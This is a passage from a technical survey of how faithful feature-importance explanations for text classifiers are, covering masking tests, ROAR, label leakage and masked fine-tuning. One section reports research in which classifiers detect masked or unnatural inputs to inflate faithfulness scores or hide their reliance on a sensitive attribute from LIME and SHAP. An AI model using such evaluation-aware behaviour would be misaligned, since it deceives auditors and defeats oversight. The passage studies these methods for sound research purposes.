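| Weight of the mask token | Drop after masking "dull" | Average drop for a random word | Gap |
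|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 8 | 24 |
| −1.5 | 0 | −10 | 10 |
| +1.5 | 64 | 40 | 24 |

"Dull" is the correct explanation for all three copies, but its comprehensiveness ranges from 0 to 0.64. Masking it always does more harm than masking a random word, so comparing it with a random baseline still supports the explanation, but doesn't make the size of the gap reliable. In a model where words and masks interact, the ranking could change too.

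The argument is a matter of degree. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a model's random initial weights also influence its predictions on ordinary text. A pretrained model's predictions on masked text also aren't purely random, because its pretraining included some masks.

Some evidence suggests that the effect is large. Hase and colleagues compared ordinary BERT models with ones that had also seen masked texts during fine-tuning. On BoolQ, the best comprehensiveness that random search could find was 0.56 for the ordinary models and 0.32 for the models used to masks. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the fine-tuning also changed which explanation method scored better. Anchors, a method that looks for a few words that almost always preserve the prediction, had better sufficiency than LIME on the ordinary models (0.12 against 0.20, where lower is better)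 but worse sufficiency on the models used to masks (0.31 against 0.27).

Hase and colleagues think high scores are easier to get when masks are unfamiliar, because it is easier to find words whose removal sends the confidence to 0 or 1. The extra training may also have changed how the models process complete texts, so the masks may not account for all of the difference. The models' accuracy on complete texts was only 0.7 points lower on average.

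*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* considers an importance measure faithful only if its scores predict what happens when someone changes the input. The model's training must also have covered inputs changed in that way.

### Confidence without the evidence

A model's confidence can also stay high on unfamiliar input when it should fall. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) found this in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* using input reduction, which repeatedly deletes the least important word, as estimated from gradients, and stops before the model's prediction changes. To find the shortest possible inputs, they used beam search, trying several deletions at each step.

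One question in the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD was "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" The model answered correctly with a confidence of 0.78. When the question was reduced to the single word "did", the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

Reduced inputs averaged 2.27 words for SQuAD questions, 1.50 for the second sentence of SNLI pairs, and 2.30 for questions about images. Feng and colleagues left the accompanying paragraph, first sentence or image intact. With the reduced versions, people's F1 score on SQuAD fell from 81 to 32, and their accuracy on the image questions fell from 76% to 41%. When people had to choose between a reduced input and an equally short one made by random deletion, they split almost evenly.

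In another SQuAD example, a paragraph states where two football teams practised, and the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The first word removed was "Broncos". Without it, a reader can't tell which team the question is about, but the model's confidence stayed at around 90%. Feng and colleagues point out that leave-one-out would not highlight "Broncos", and that the flaw is in the model rather than the explanation. The low score is faithful because the model made little use of the word.

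They attribute the results mainly to overconfidence, since training had never taught the models to be unsure about nonsense. To test this, they fine-tuned the models to be uncertain about reduced inputs while still answering complete ones. The average reduced SQuAD question grew from 2.27 to 4.97 words, and accuracy on complete questions rose slightly, from 77.4% to 78.0%. The question about Tesla now shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?", which the model answered with a confidence of 0.52.

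Alternatively, the models may never have needed the whole question. The paragraph about Tesla mentions few things that money could have been spent on, so a model might guess the answer from the paragraph alone. Similarly, Ju and colleagues found that their reading-comprehension model usually gave the same answer when they deleted the question.

A smaller experiment by Feng and colleagues suggests that the training data contributed to this. They gave 150 reduced SNLI inputs to a second model with a different design, and it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time. With three possible labels, two models reacting arbitrarily would agree about a third of the time. So a model's behaviour on strange inputs can reflect patterns it learned from data, and isn't always as arbitrary as in the word classifier example.

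Input reduction is also a search for extreme cases, because it keeps only deletions that leave the prediction unchanged. An ordinary masking test will produce fewer of them. But sufficiency is still vulnerable to such cases, because it gives a good score to a few words that preserve the model's confidence on their own. The word "did" has a sufficiency of 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13, which is better than the full question's score of 0.

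These experiments used models from before BERT, but later models show related behaviour. In *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021) took a dataset similar to SNLI and sorted the words of each example's second sentence alphabetically. The model kept its prediction in 79% of cases, with an average confidence of about 95%.

Generative models also tolerate missing text. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) removed an average of 65.3% of the characters from prompts containing worked examples, without changing the content of the output. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found that language models answer multiple-choice questions surprisingly well from the choices alone, some by inferring the missing question. A person might use the same strategy, so confidence on partial input is not always a defect.

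### Five ways of taking tokens out

If the trouble comes from unfamiliar input, a less disruptive replacement method should help. Hase and colleagues compared five:

| Method | What it does to a removed token |
|---|---|
| Attention mask | Keeps it in place but stops the model from attending to it |
| Mask token | Puts the mask token in its place |
| Deletion | Cuts it out, which makes the text shorter |
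| Zero vector | Sets its embedding to zeros |
| Substitute words | Fills the gap with words that a masked language model suggests, and averages the predictions |

They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on SNLI and on SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences, with ten training runs for each combination. Then they removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and recorded how far accuracy fell. Each removal method takes away the same tokens, so a larger fall suggests that the method disturbed the model more.

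The attention mask and the mask token did best. On SNLI, the better of the two beat the third-best method by up to 1.6 points for BERT and up to 5.5 points for RoBERTa. On SST-2, zero vectors were up to 10.5 points worse than mask tokens for BERT, and deletion was up to 4.7 points worse than the attention mask for RoBERTa. Hase and colleagues therefore recommend the attention mask or the mask token for models that have not been trained on incomplete texts.

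Substitute words did worst, often by more than 10 points, which is surprising because they produce the most natural text. One likely reason is that a substitute can add new evidence. If "terrible" replaces "superb", the sentence is still ordinary but supports the opposite verdict.

The comparison was also unfair to substitution. For each of the other four methods, Hase and colleagues drew ten random selections of tokens per text and took the majority prediction, but substitution was so slow that they used only one selection. With 80% of the tokens removed, a given token has an 89% chance of appearing in at least one of ten selections, so the majority vote draws on far more of the text than a single prediction does. Some of the 10-point gap may come from this.

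Accuracy is an imperfect measure of how strange an input is to a model, because a method could also do well by leaving clues about the missing word. None of the methods alone solved the problem. When Hase and colleagues also trained BERT on incomplete SNLI texts, its accuracy on such texts rose by up to 22.9 points, and the remaining differences between methods almost disappeared.

According to *ICE*, the choice of replacement also matters for generative models. *From Plausible to Actionable* warns that unnatural text can cause unrelated behaviour in these models, such as refusing to answer.

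### Raising the score without improving the explanation

Incomplete texts are unfamiliar to the model and also easy to recognise, so the scores can be manipulated. Hsia and colleagues wrapped a film-review classifier in a program that contains a second BERT model, trained to tell complete reviews from incomplete ones. For incomplete reviews, the second model also identifies which class the highlights were meant to support. The program then outputs almost no confidence in that class if the highlighted words are missing, and full confidence if only the highlighted words are left.

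The highlights covered 10% of each review, and the F1 score on complete reviews stayed at 92.4. These are the comprehensiveness scores:

| Explanation | Original classifier | With the program |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

The program reversed the ranking of the three importance measures, and random words scored better with the program than LIME did without it. Hsia and colleagues conclude that comprehensiveness and sufficiency are unsuitable as benchmarks, but don't rule out that someone will find a measure that works.

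Training a model on masked text doesn't necessarily prevent this kind of manipulation. EVAL-X uses a separate evaluator, trained on randomly masked texts, to check whether the highlighted words alone lead to the correct label. Hsia and colleagues highlighted the ten words in each film review that were most typical of the classifier's predicted label in the training data, without examining how the classifier had reached that prediction. The evaluator still labeled 83.7% of the reviews correctly from these words, close enough to the classifier's own accuracy of 92.5% for the highlights to pass.

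These results make it unwise to trust a public ranking in which researchers submit both the model and the explanations. They matter much less to a developer comparing several importance measures on one ordinary classifier, because the classifier contains no such program.

In the left-hand column of the table, removing a random 10% of the words lowered the original classifier's confidence by only 0.01, so missing words alone had little effect. Removing the 10% that LIME ranked highest lowered its confidence by 0.38, and most of that drop must be due to which words were missing.

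The reassurance is weaker when more of the text is removed. On MultiRC, a set of questions about paragraphs, removing a random 10% of the words lowered the classifier's confidence by 0.10, and removing a random 90% lowered it by 0.39. The larger drop could come from lost evidence, strange input or both. On film reviews, removing all but a random 10% of the words lowered confidence by only 0.06. A tenth of a long review may contain enough opinion to classify it, or the classifier may be as overconfident as the models Feng and colleagues studied.

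Someone may also have manipulated the model. A company facing an outside audit, for example, might want its model to look fair. Hsia and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers built a classifier that relied on a sensitive attribute and hid this from LIME and SHAP. Both methods test a model on unnatural inputs, which the classifier could detect and classify differently.

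## Retraining after masking, and the problem of redundant tokens

A classifier that has never seen masks may perform poorly on masked inputs, so Hooker and colleagues proposed running the test on a new classifier trained on data with the same parts missing. They developed this method, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), on photographs, and Madsen and colleagues adapted it to text. The adaptation also had to deal with redundancy, because a text often contains the same evidence twice and a model can lose one copy without changing its prediction.

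### ROAR step by step

ROAR tests an importance measure in five steps:

1. Train a classifier on the original images.
2. Use the importance measure to score every pixel of every image, in the training set as well as the test set.
3. Replace the highest-scoring pixels of each image, say the top 10%, with an average colour.
4. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
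5. Repeat with larger shares of the pixels, and do the same with randomly chosen pixels for comparison.

During training, the new classifier learns that the average colour carries no information. Any loss of accuracy should then come from missing evidence. For text, the steps are the same but use mask tokens instead of the average colour.

Hooker and colleagues applied ROAR to 18 importance measures on three image collections. Training results vary slightly from run to run, so they trained five classifiers on each altered dataset. With 540 altered datasets, that came to 2,700 training runs. These are some of the accuracies (in %) after they removed 90% of the pixels, where a lower figure is better for the measure:

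| Pixels removed by | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.7 | 84.5 | 66.7 |
| Random choice | 63.5 | 68.4 | 38.1 |
| Gradient | 66.8 | 78.4 | 56.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2 | 80.9 | 60.3 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1 | 8.3 | 12.4 |
| VarGrad | 10.4 | 15.7 | 9.2 |

The last two measures add random noise to an image 15 times and compute the gradient each time. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of the results, and VarGrad takes their variance. Both did far better than a random ranking of pixels. The gradient and integrated gradients did worse than random at every level of removal, although they had seemed to work without retraining, because accuracy fell quickly when the pixels they ranked highest were removed.

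Hooker and colleagues argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original classifier. If accuracy doesn't drop, either the pixels were useless or the same information remains elsewhere in the image.

### When two words carry the same information

Madsen and colleagues illustrate redundancy with the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." Either "great" or "liked" is enough to show that the review is positive. Imagine a classifier whose logit is −1, plus 3 if the text contains "great", "liked" or both:

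| Words left | Logit | Confidence in "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| "great" and "liked" | 2 | 0.881 |
| only "great" | 2 | 0.881 |
| only "liked" | 2 | 0.881 |
| neither | −1 | 0.269 |

Masking either word alone changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives both a score of zero, the same as "the". Yet together they account for the entire difference of 0.612. Gradients can fail in the same way, as *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) shows with a small network in which either of two inputs is enough for the full output. Shapley values avoid the problem here by giving each word half the difference, 0.306.

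Retraining also complicates the test, because the new model can use evidence that the original model ignored. Suppose a classifier relies on "great" but has learned a very small negative weight for "liked", from reviews that begin "I liked the idea, but". A correct signed explanation ranks "great" first and "liked" last. ROAR masks "great" throughout the dataset and trains a new classifier, which learns to use "liked" instead. Accuracy stays high until "liked" is masked too, at the very end. Random masking will often have removed both words by then, so the correct explanation scores worse than a random ranking.

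Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, identify negative scores as a main reason for ROAR's poor results with images. Ranking features by signed score removes the evidence for the correct class first and leaves the features with negative scores in place. Those features can still be informative about the correct class, for example when they support two similar classes but favor the other one. When they removed 90% of the features by the size of their integrated-gradients scores, ignoring the sign, the retrained model's accuracy was 6% lower than with random removal. Hooker and colleagues had seen a similar but smaller effect. Squaring the scores, which also discards the sign, made the basic measures slightly better than random.

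Ignoring the sign doesn't solve the redundancy problem, however. If a model never used "liked", the word's score is near zero with or without its sign.

### Recomputing importance after each step

Hooker and colleagues recognised that accuracy might not fall until every redundant copy is gone. They recommended testing several levels of removal and looking for a sudden drop. They also mentioned recomputing importance after each retraining, which they thought necessary for some very simple models but not for deep networks.

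Madsen and colleagues built their method, Recursive ROAR, around this recomputation. They mask a small share of the tokens, retrain the model, and use it to compute new importance scores for the remaining text. These scores determine which tokens to mask next. In the example, the first round masks "great". The retrained model depends on "liked", so a good importance measure will rank that word first, and the second round will mask it.

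The table below compares the fixed ranking, which leaves "liked" until last, with the recomputed ranking and the average of all random orders for the eight-word review. For simplicity, we assume that every retrained model has a confidence of 0.881 if either word remains and 0.269 if neither does.

| Words masked | Fixed ranking | Recomputed ranking | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
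| 1 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.269 | 0.859 |
| 4 | 0.881 | 0.269 | 0.750 |
| 6 | 0.881 | 0.269 | 0.553 |
| 7 | 0.881 | 0.269 | 0.422 |
| 8 | 0.269 | 0.269 | 0.269 |

The measure that failed with a fixed ranking passes easily when its scores are recomputed. But recomputing can't help a measure that misses both words at the start. For a classifier that responds to either word, leave-one-out gives all eight words a score of zero, so its first choice is arbitrary. One of the two words scores 0.612 only after the other is removed.

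Recomputing also changes what the test evaluates. In the second round, the measure gets credit for finding "liked" in a retrained model, although the first explanation never highlighted that word. A good result is therefore evidence for the procedure of applying the measure to a series of models. Someone who sees only the first explanation still finds just one of the two words highlighted.

Madsen and colleagues validated the method on artificial data in which the informative features are known. The data has 16 features, of which four are informative and can substitute for one another. When Hooker and colleagues tested the worst possible ranking on their similar dataset, ROAR correctly showed no loss of accuracy until the 12 uninformative features had been removed.

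Redundancy makes it harder to recognise a ranking that is good but imperfect. A perfect ranking removes the four informative features first, so the information runs out once a quarter of the features are gone. With a random order, there is still a 96% chance that at least one informative feature remains after eight removals. But a ranking that finds three of the four and puts the last one near the bottom also leaves the information available almost to the end. Scoring the remaining features again after retraining may reveal the missed one, because the retrained model now has to use it. In 2024, Madsen and colleagues described redundancy as a limitation of ROAR that their recursive version had solved.

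### A single score for the masking curve

Madsen and colleagues summarise each test in one number, the relative area between curves (RACU). Let xᵢ be the share of tokens masked at step i, pᵢ the model's performance when the importance measure chooses the tokens, and bᵢ its performance with random tokens. Let b₁₀₀ be the performance with every token masked. Then

RACU = Σ ½(xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ)[(bᵢ − pᵢ) + (bᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ₊₁)] / Σ ½(xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ)[(bᵢ − b₁₀₀) + (bᵢ₊₁ − b₁₀₀)]

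The score is the area between the random curve and the explanation's curve, divided by the corresponding area for a hypothetical perfect explanation, which would reduce performance to the fully masked level immediately. A score of 0% means the explanation is no better than random, 100% is the theoretical optimum, and a negative score means that random masking reduced performance more than masking guided by the explanation.

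If performance is measured by confidence, the recomputed ranking in the example has a RACU of 73%, while the fixed ranking has −36%. No ranking could reach 100% on this review, because two words must be masked before the confidence changes. Equally good explanations can therefore get different scores on datasets with different amounts of redundancy.

A signed measure can also have a RACU above 100%. For the toy sentence about the superb acting, the signed ranking scores 366% and the absolute ranking scores 99%. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical optimum applies only to absolute measures, because a signed measure can push the model towards the opposite label.

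### Results for two models and eight datasets

Madsen and colleagues used Recursive ROAR to test four importance measures: attention, the gradient, input times gradient and integrated gradients. They trained two kinds of classifier, RoBERTa and a recurrent network (a bidirectional LSTM) with a single attention layer, and tested attention only on the recurrent network. They used eight datasets, covering sentiment, medical records, sentence pairs, and artificial stories with questions, and repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

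On SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs, integrated gradients had a RACU of −13.9% for the recurrent network and 56.7% for RoBERTa. A developer who tested the method on only one of these models could have misjudged how well it works on the other. Attention scored 36.5% on the recurrent network, so words with high attention were much more useful to the model than random ones, although the debate over alternative attention weights had suggested that attention might be a poor explanation.

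The results also depend on the task. These are the scores for RoBERTa on short film reviews (SST-2) and on bAbI-2, a set of artificial stories in which answering a question requires combining two facts:

| Importance measure | SST-2 | bAbI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 26.1% | 57.8% |
| Input times gradient | 18.6% | 48.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 32.9% | 42.0% |

Integrated gradients was the best of the three on the film reviews and the worst on the stories. Its 95% confidence interval doesn't overlap with the plain gradient's on either dataset, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance.

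Integrated gradients fell to −27.9% for RoBERTa on bAbI-3, where a question requires three facts. The confidence interval is wide, so the exact value is weak evidence. Unstable training could be one cause, since Madsen and colleagues later noted that RoBERTa's default training settings are not meant for artificial datasets like bAbI.

Madsen and colleagues conclude that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task, and point out that this contradicts earlier evaluations of attention and of image explanations. Hooker and colleagues, for example, had found nearly the same pattern on all three image collections. Bastings and colleagues, whose planted-cue tests involve no retraining after masking, also found that the best measure depended on the model. Agreement between the two kinds of test makes the conclusion more convincing than either would alone.

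### Masking can leak the label

A negative score can also have a cause unrelated to the quality of the explanation. An importance measure chooses tokens by their effect on a particular class, so the masks can reveal that class to the retrained model. Madsen and colleagues observe that if an explanation masks "bad" only in negative reviews, any "bad" that remains is a sign of a positive review.

For example, suppose a dataset has 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews, and "bad" appears in 100 of the positive ones and 400 of the negative ones. Before masking, a review with "bad" is negative 80% of the time. If masking based on the explanation removes the word from all 400 negative reviews but leaves it in the positive ones, every review that still contains "bad" is positive. The retrained model can then use "bad" to identify the 100 positive reviews in which the word used to be misleading.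 An absolute measure would probably cause less leakage of this kind, because masking based on it tends to remove "bad" from both classes.

The highlighted words need not relate to sentiment. If most reviews contain both "and" and "the", an explanation that highlighted "and" in positive reviews and "the" in negative ones would give the retrained model a reliable cue to the label.

Madsen and colleagues claim that leakage can only make an importance measure look less faithful than it is. They argue that a leak gives the retrained model extra information, which raises its performance, and a measure does well on the test only if performance falls. Random masks don't leak, so leakage can raise the explanation's curve towards or above the random one but can't lower it. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) also says that its own masks, which it chooses independently of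 both the image and the class, don't leak.

This argument is a reason to trust positive scores more and negative scores less. The −13.9% score on SNLI might mean that integrated gradients ranked the tokens badly, that its masks leaked the label, or both. Comparisons between measures are also uncertain, because a measure whose masks leak the label more can rank below a less faithful one.

### Leaks through the shape of the mask

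The positions of the masks can reveal the label even if the remaining words do not. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) noted that a retrained model gains extra cues from the positions of missing pixels. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or right side of an image. A good explanation highlights the object. Removing the object's pixels leaves a blank area on the same side, so the retrained classifier can still give the right answer, and the explanation fails the test.

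They measured the leak on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. When the masks came from one variant of integrated gradients, a classifier that saw only the masks and no pixel values reached almost 80% accuracy. With the full images, accuracy was 85%.

To separate the two sources of information, Rong and colleagues use mutual information, written I, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. If C is the class, M the mask and x′ the altered input, then

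I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side determines how accurate the retrained model can be. The first term on the right is the information about the class that the remaining features add to what the mask provides, which is what the test should measure. The second term is the leak, the information that the mask itself provides about the class. The third reduces the leak if the altered input doesn't fully reveal where the mask was. With a fixed replacement value, the altered input shows exactly which features are missing, so the third term is close to zero and the whole leak affects the result. A special mask token has the same drawback in text, since it marks every missing position.

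Positions can be informative in text too. Jacovi and Goldberg's classifier, given only the pattern of highlighted positions, did better than chance, but by much less than the classifier for photographs did.

Rong and colleagues reduced the leak by making it hard to tell which pixels were missing. Their method, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), estimates each missing pixel from its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones, and then adds a little random noise. They ranked eight importance measures with two versions of the test, one removing the most important pixels first and the other the least important. When they filled the missing pixels with a fixed colour and retrained the model, the rank correlation between the two versions was −0.01. With the estimated pixels, it rose to 0.61.

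The estimated pixels also made retraining largely unnecessary. When the most important pixels were removed first, the rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 using estimated pixels and 0.15 using a fixed colour. Skipping retraining cut the time to test one measure from 3,903 seconds to 33.

This solution relies on neighbouring pixels being very similar, with a correlation of 0.89 on CIFAR-10. Words are different, since the average of the words around "superb" isn't a word.

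### Keeping the important tokens

Another way to deal with redundancy is to keep the highest-scoring features, remove the rest and retrain. An explanation that gives a high score only to "great" then passes, because the new model can classify the review from "great" alone. Cai and colleagues prefer this test because it checks whether the explanation identified features that the model used, without requiring it to identify every feature in the data that a model could use.

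Leakage has the opposite effect here, because the extra information raises the retrained model's accuracy, and higher accuracy now counts in the explanation's favour. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, studied this in tests that keep the top features, using a single evaluation model trained on random masks. They proved that if an importance measure uses the true label, the selected features can predict that label better than the full input does, because the selection leaves out evidence for the other classes.

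In a medical example, a hospital note contains the phrase "pt denies chest pain" ("pt" is short for "patient"). Given the full note, the patient has a 55% chance of returning to hospital. If the explanation leaves out "denies", the chance appears to be 80%. Using the model's predicted label avoids leaking the true label on average, but in particular cases it can still make the predicted class seem more likely than it is.

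The two kinds of test, keeping only the top-ranked pixels and removing them, can give contradictory results on the same data. Hooker and colleagues kept only the top 10% of pixels in Birdsnap, a collection of bird photographs, and retrained. Accuracy was 62.6% for integrated gradients, 55.0% for VarGrad and 37.2% for random pixels. But integrated gradients did much worse than both when the top-ranked pixels were removed instead.

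A leak would explain this pattern well because it raises accuracy in both tests, which improves integrated gradients' result in the first and worsens it in the second. Negative scores could also explain part of the pattern. Either way, the well-known result that popular measures are no better than guessing is partly caused by the test itself.

### High scores without knowledge of the model

Leakage makes explanations look worse, but retraining can also make them look better than they are. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred the scores that importance measures gave to pixels. Blurring uses no information about the model, so it can't make an explanation more informative about the model's decisions. Yet it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and a similar smoothing operation did so in 74. ROAD had the same weakness, with blurring improving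 results in 78 comparisons and the similar operation in 76.

They trace the effect to the shape of the missing area. In another collection of bird photographs, they removed half of each image without using an explanation to choose the pixels. The retrained classifier was 71.0% accurate when the missing pixels were scattered at random and 28.2% accurate when they formed a single rectangle. Scattered pixels are easy to infer from their neighbours, while a rectangle can hide an entire bird. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad appeared to remove whole objects, so part of these methods' large advantage may come from the shape of their masks.

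Song and colleagues tested only images and say that the bias may take a different form in text, but their underlying argument also applies to words. ROAR gives a high score to any choice of features that removes information about the label, whether or not the choice came from the model. A ready-made list of emotional words would probably do well on film reviews, as it would in an ordinary masking test. So even if leakage can only make ROAR understate faithfulness, ROAR could still overstate it for other reasons.

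### The retrained model is a different model

The most basic objection to ROAR is that it tests a retrained model, not the one whose explanations people want to check. *GANMEX* (2020), which proposes a way to choose baselines for explanations, describes ROAR as more of an indicator of how well a method finds a dataset's key features. Madsen and colleagues accept that Recursive ROAR measures faithfulness for a model architecture, not for one trained model. In 2024, they called it dangerous to analyse one model and deploy another.

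If the newsgroup classifier from Ribeiro and colleagues' work relies on "Posting", a faithful explanation should highlight that word. ROAR would mask it and train a new classifier, which could learn to use words about religion instead. Accuracy might hardly change, and it could even rise. The explanation would then score poorly, even though it correctly identified a defect in the original classifier.

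Hooker and colleagues knew that the retrained model differs from the original, but they defended ROAR by arguing that a drop in accuracy is still good evidence about the original. This is more plausible when the dataset offers only one way to do the task, because with several, the two models can use different ones. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still considers ROAR one of the more defensible tests of faithfulness because it controls for unfamiliar inputs. That control is a reasonable argument for using ROAR to choose an importance measure for a type of model and task, but a weaker one for using it to check the explanation of a single decision.

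Retraining also takes a lot of compute. A Recursive ROAR experiment that masks 10% of the tokens at a time and uses five seeds requires 50 training runs for one importance measure on one dataset. Each step needs new explanations for the entire training set, and the steps can't run in parallel because each one depends on the one before it.

Cai and colleagues reduce both problems by keeping the original model's hidden layers fixed and retraining only its final classification layer. The model can then adapt to incomplete inputs without learning to extract features it had ignored. With 10% of the data and 10% of the training epochs (passes through the data), this was about 100 times as fast as full retraining. However, the measured predictions still come from a different final layer than the one in use.

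## Models trained to accept masked text

Before deploying a classifier, developers can train it once to accept masked text instead of retraining it for every test. They can then test every importance measure on the same model that they deploy.

### Counterfactual training

Hase and colleagues call their version counterfactual training, because a masked text represents what the text would have been without certain words. They add a second copy of every training example to the batch, with the same label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. They choose both the percentage and the tokens to keep at random. At 20%, a copy of "The plot is dull but the acting is superb" might keep only "plot" and "superb".

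Ideally, these copies would lack the same words that later tests remove. But an explanation can take thousands of forward passes to compute, which is too much computation to repeat for every training example, so Hase and colleagues remove random words instead. Training this way lowers accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points.

The four rates are the same as in the sufficiency test. The comprehensiveness test keeps between 50% and 95% of a text, but training at these rates includes no examples between half texts and complete texts.

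### Masked fine-tuning

Madsen and colleagues closed this gap in 2024 by drawing the masking rate from the whole range. Their method, masked fine-tuning, works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of training texts and select every second one for masking.
2. For each selected text, draw a rate between 0% and 100%, with all values equally likely.
3. Replace each token of that text with the mask token, with a probability equal to the rate.
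4. Leave the other half of the batch whole, and train on both halves with the original labels.
5. After each pass through the data, measure performance on a validation set that contains every text twice, once whole and once randomly masked. Keep the version of the model that does best on this combined set.

Both halves go into the same batch because switching between them from one step to the next can make training unstable.

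In the ideal case, this training teaches the model to output

f(visible words) = P(label | visible words)

that is, how often texts with these visible words have each label. The masks fall at random, so their positions contain no information about the label, and the leak that troubles ROAR can't arise. After masked fine-tuning, RoBERTa classifiers no longer did worse on fully masked texts than a classifier that always outputs the most common class.

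Madsen and colleagues also tried masking every training text. This made the models worse on complete texts and often kept training from converging. When they left half of each batch unmasked, performance on complete texts did not fall, and it rose on some tasks, but the models needed roughly twice as many passes through the data. Up to three of five training runs of the larger RoBERTa model were unstable on the artificial stories of bAbI-2 and bAbI-3, and the averages leave out runs that did not converge.

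### Checking whether masked texts are familiar

Random masking in training may not prepare a model for the masks an explanation produces. Suppose five of a review's 50 tokens are opinion words. Masking five tokens at random would select exactly those five about once in 2.1 million attempts, so the model may never be trained on a review with only its opinion words masked.

Madsen and colleagues therefore checked the masked texts separately for each importance measure, using MaSF (Max-Simes-Fisher), a statistical test that other researchers had developed for images. It compares the model's internal activity on a test text with its activity on validation texts that were randomly masked in the same way as the training data.

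The model represents each token as a long list of numbers in every layer. For each place in the list, MaSF takes the highest value that occurs anywhere in the text and checks how unusual it is among the validation texts:

p = min( P(Z ≤ z), 1 − P(Z ≤ z) )

Here z is the value for the test text and Z is the value for a validation text. If 3 of 1,000 validation texts have a higher value, p is 0.003.

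Some of these thousands of comparisons will look extreme by chance, so MaSF combines them in a way that allows for this. Within a layer it uses Simes's method, which sorts the N p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the i-th one by N/i, and takes the lowest result. For p-values of 0.02, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.90, the products are 0.08, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.90. The combined value is therefore 0.08, which is too high to reject at the usual 5% threshold even though one of the four p-values is 0.02. MaSF then combines the layers with Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of their p-values, and combines all the texts in the test set with Simes's method.

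A final p-value below 5% means that activity this unusual would be rare if the test texts came from the same source as the validation texts. A high p-value means only that MaSF found no difference. It could have missed a real one, such as a difference that doesn't affect the highest values. The test also assumes that the texts are familiar, so it can reject familiarity but can't prove it, as Madsen and colleagues acknowledge. They consider the p-values together with the models' performance, which MaSF doesn't measure.

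After masked fine-tuning, MaSF generally no longer flagged masked texts as unfamiliar, whichever importance measure had chosen the masks. On a few datasets, including bAbI-2, it still flagged fully masked texts. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the test, which has little to compare these texts with because very few validation texts are almost completely masked. The models' good performance on fully masked texts supports this explanation, but the explanation also means that neither a pass nor a failure is conclusive on its own.

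### Results on 16 datasets

The masking test follows Recursive ROAR and masks another 10% of the tokens at each step, but it doesn't retrain the model. Madsen and colleagues tested nine importance measures on two sizes of RoBERTa, using 16 datasets that cover sentiment, medical diagnosis, grammar, paraphrases, sentence pairs and question answering.

The procedure measures performance against the correct label and generates explanations for that same label. When the model gets a text wrong, the procedure therefore evaluates an explanation of the correct label rather than of the model's answer.

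These are the RACU scores of the smaller RoBERTa model on the film-review sentences of SST-2:

| Importance measure | Absolute | Signed |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (L2 norm) | 40.4% | – |
| Gradient (L1 norm) | 40.3% | – |
| Input times gradient | 23.5% | −12.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 45.3% | 105.6% |
| Leave-one-out | 54.9% | 171.3% |
| Beam search | – | 187.3% |

On SST-2, a RACU of 100% means that accuracy falls immediately to about 51%, the share of the more common class. Masking words according to a signed ranking can push accuracy lower, because it hides the words that support the correct label and leaves those that oppose it.

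Madsen and colleagues also report the area between the curves before dividing it by the optimum, which lets us estimate the model's accuracy. Averaged over all levels of masking, it was about 81% with random masks, 69% with the gradient, 30% with signed leave-one-out and 25% with beam search. Accuracy can fall below 50% even when the model is working properly, because the words left after masking can suggest the wrong label. Without "superb" and "acting", for example, the rest of the toy sentence suggests a negative review.

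Absolute measures can't be used to target the opposite label in this way, and Madsen and colleagues let readers decide whether comparing the two kinds of measure is fair.

Signed input times gradient had a negative score on eight of the 16 datasets for the smaller model. With ROAR, a negative score might come from a leak. A leak can't explain the negative scores here, so they are better evidence that the measure ranks tokens badly on RoBERTa. The result is odd because integrated gradients, which multiplies the same inputs by an average of several gradients, did well. Madsen and colleagues suggest trying integrated gradients without the multiplication.

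Some scores differ greatly from those from Recursive ROAR. Absolute integrated gradients scored 100.9% on bAbI-3, compared with −27.9% under Recursive ROAR, although on IMDB the two tests gave nearly the same score (35.4% and 35.1%). Madsen and colleagues call the comparison imperfect because the models were trained differently and only one of the tests can leak the label.

### Do masking methods win by design?

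Madsen and colleagues conclude that masking-based importance measures become consistently more faithful on their models. Leave-one-out is almost the same procedure as the test, so its success might seem circular.

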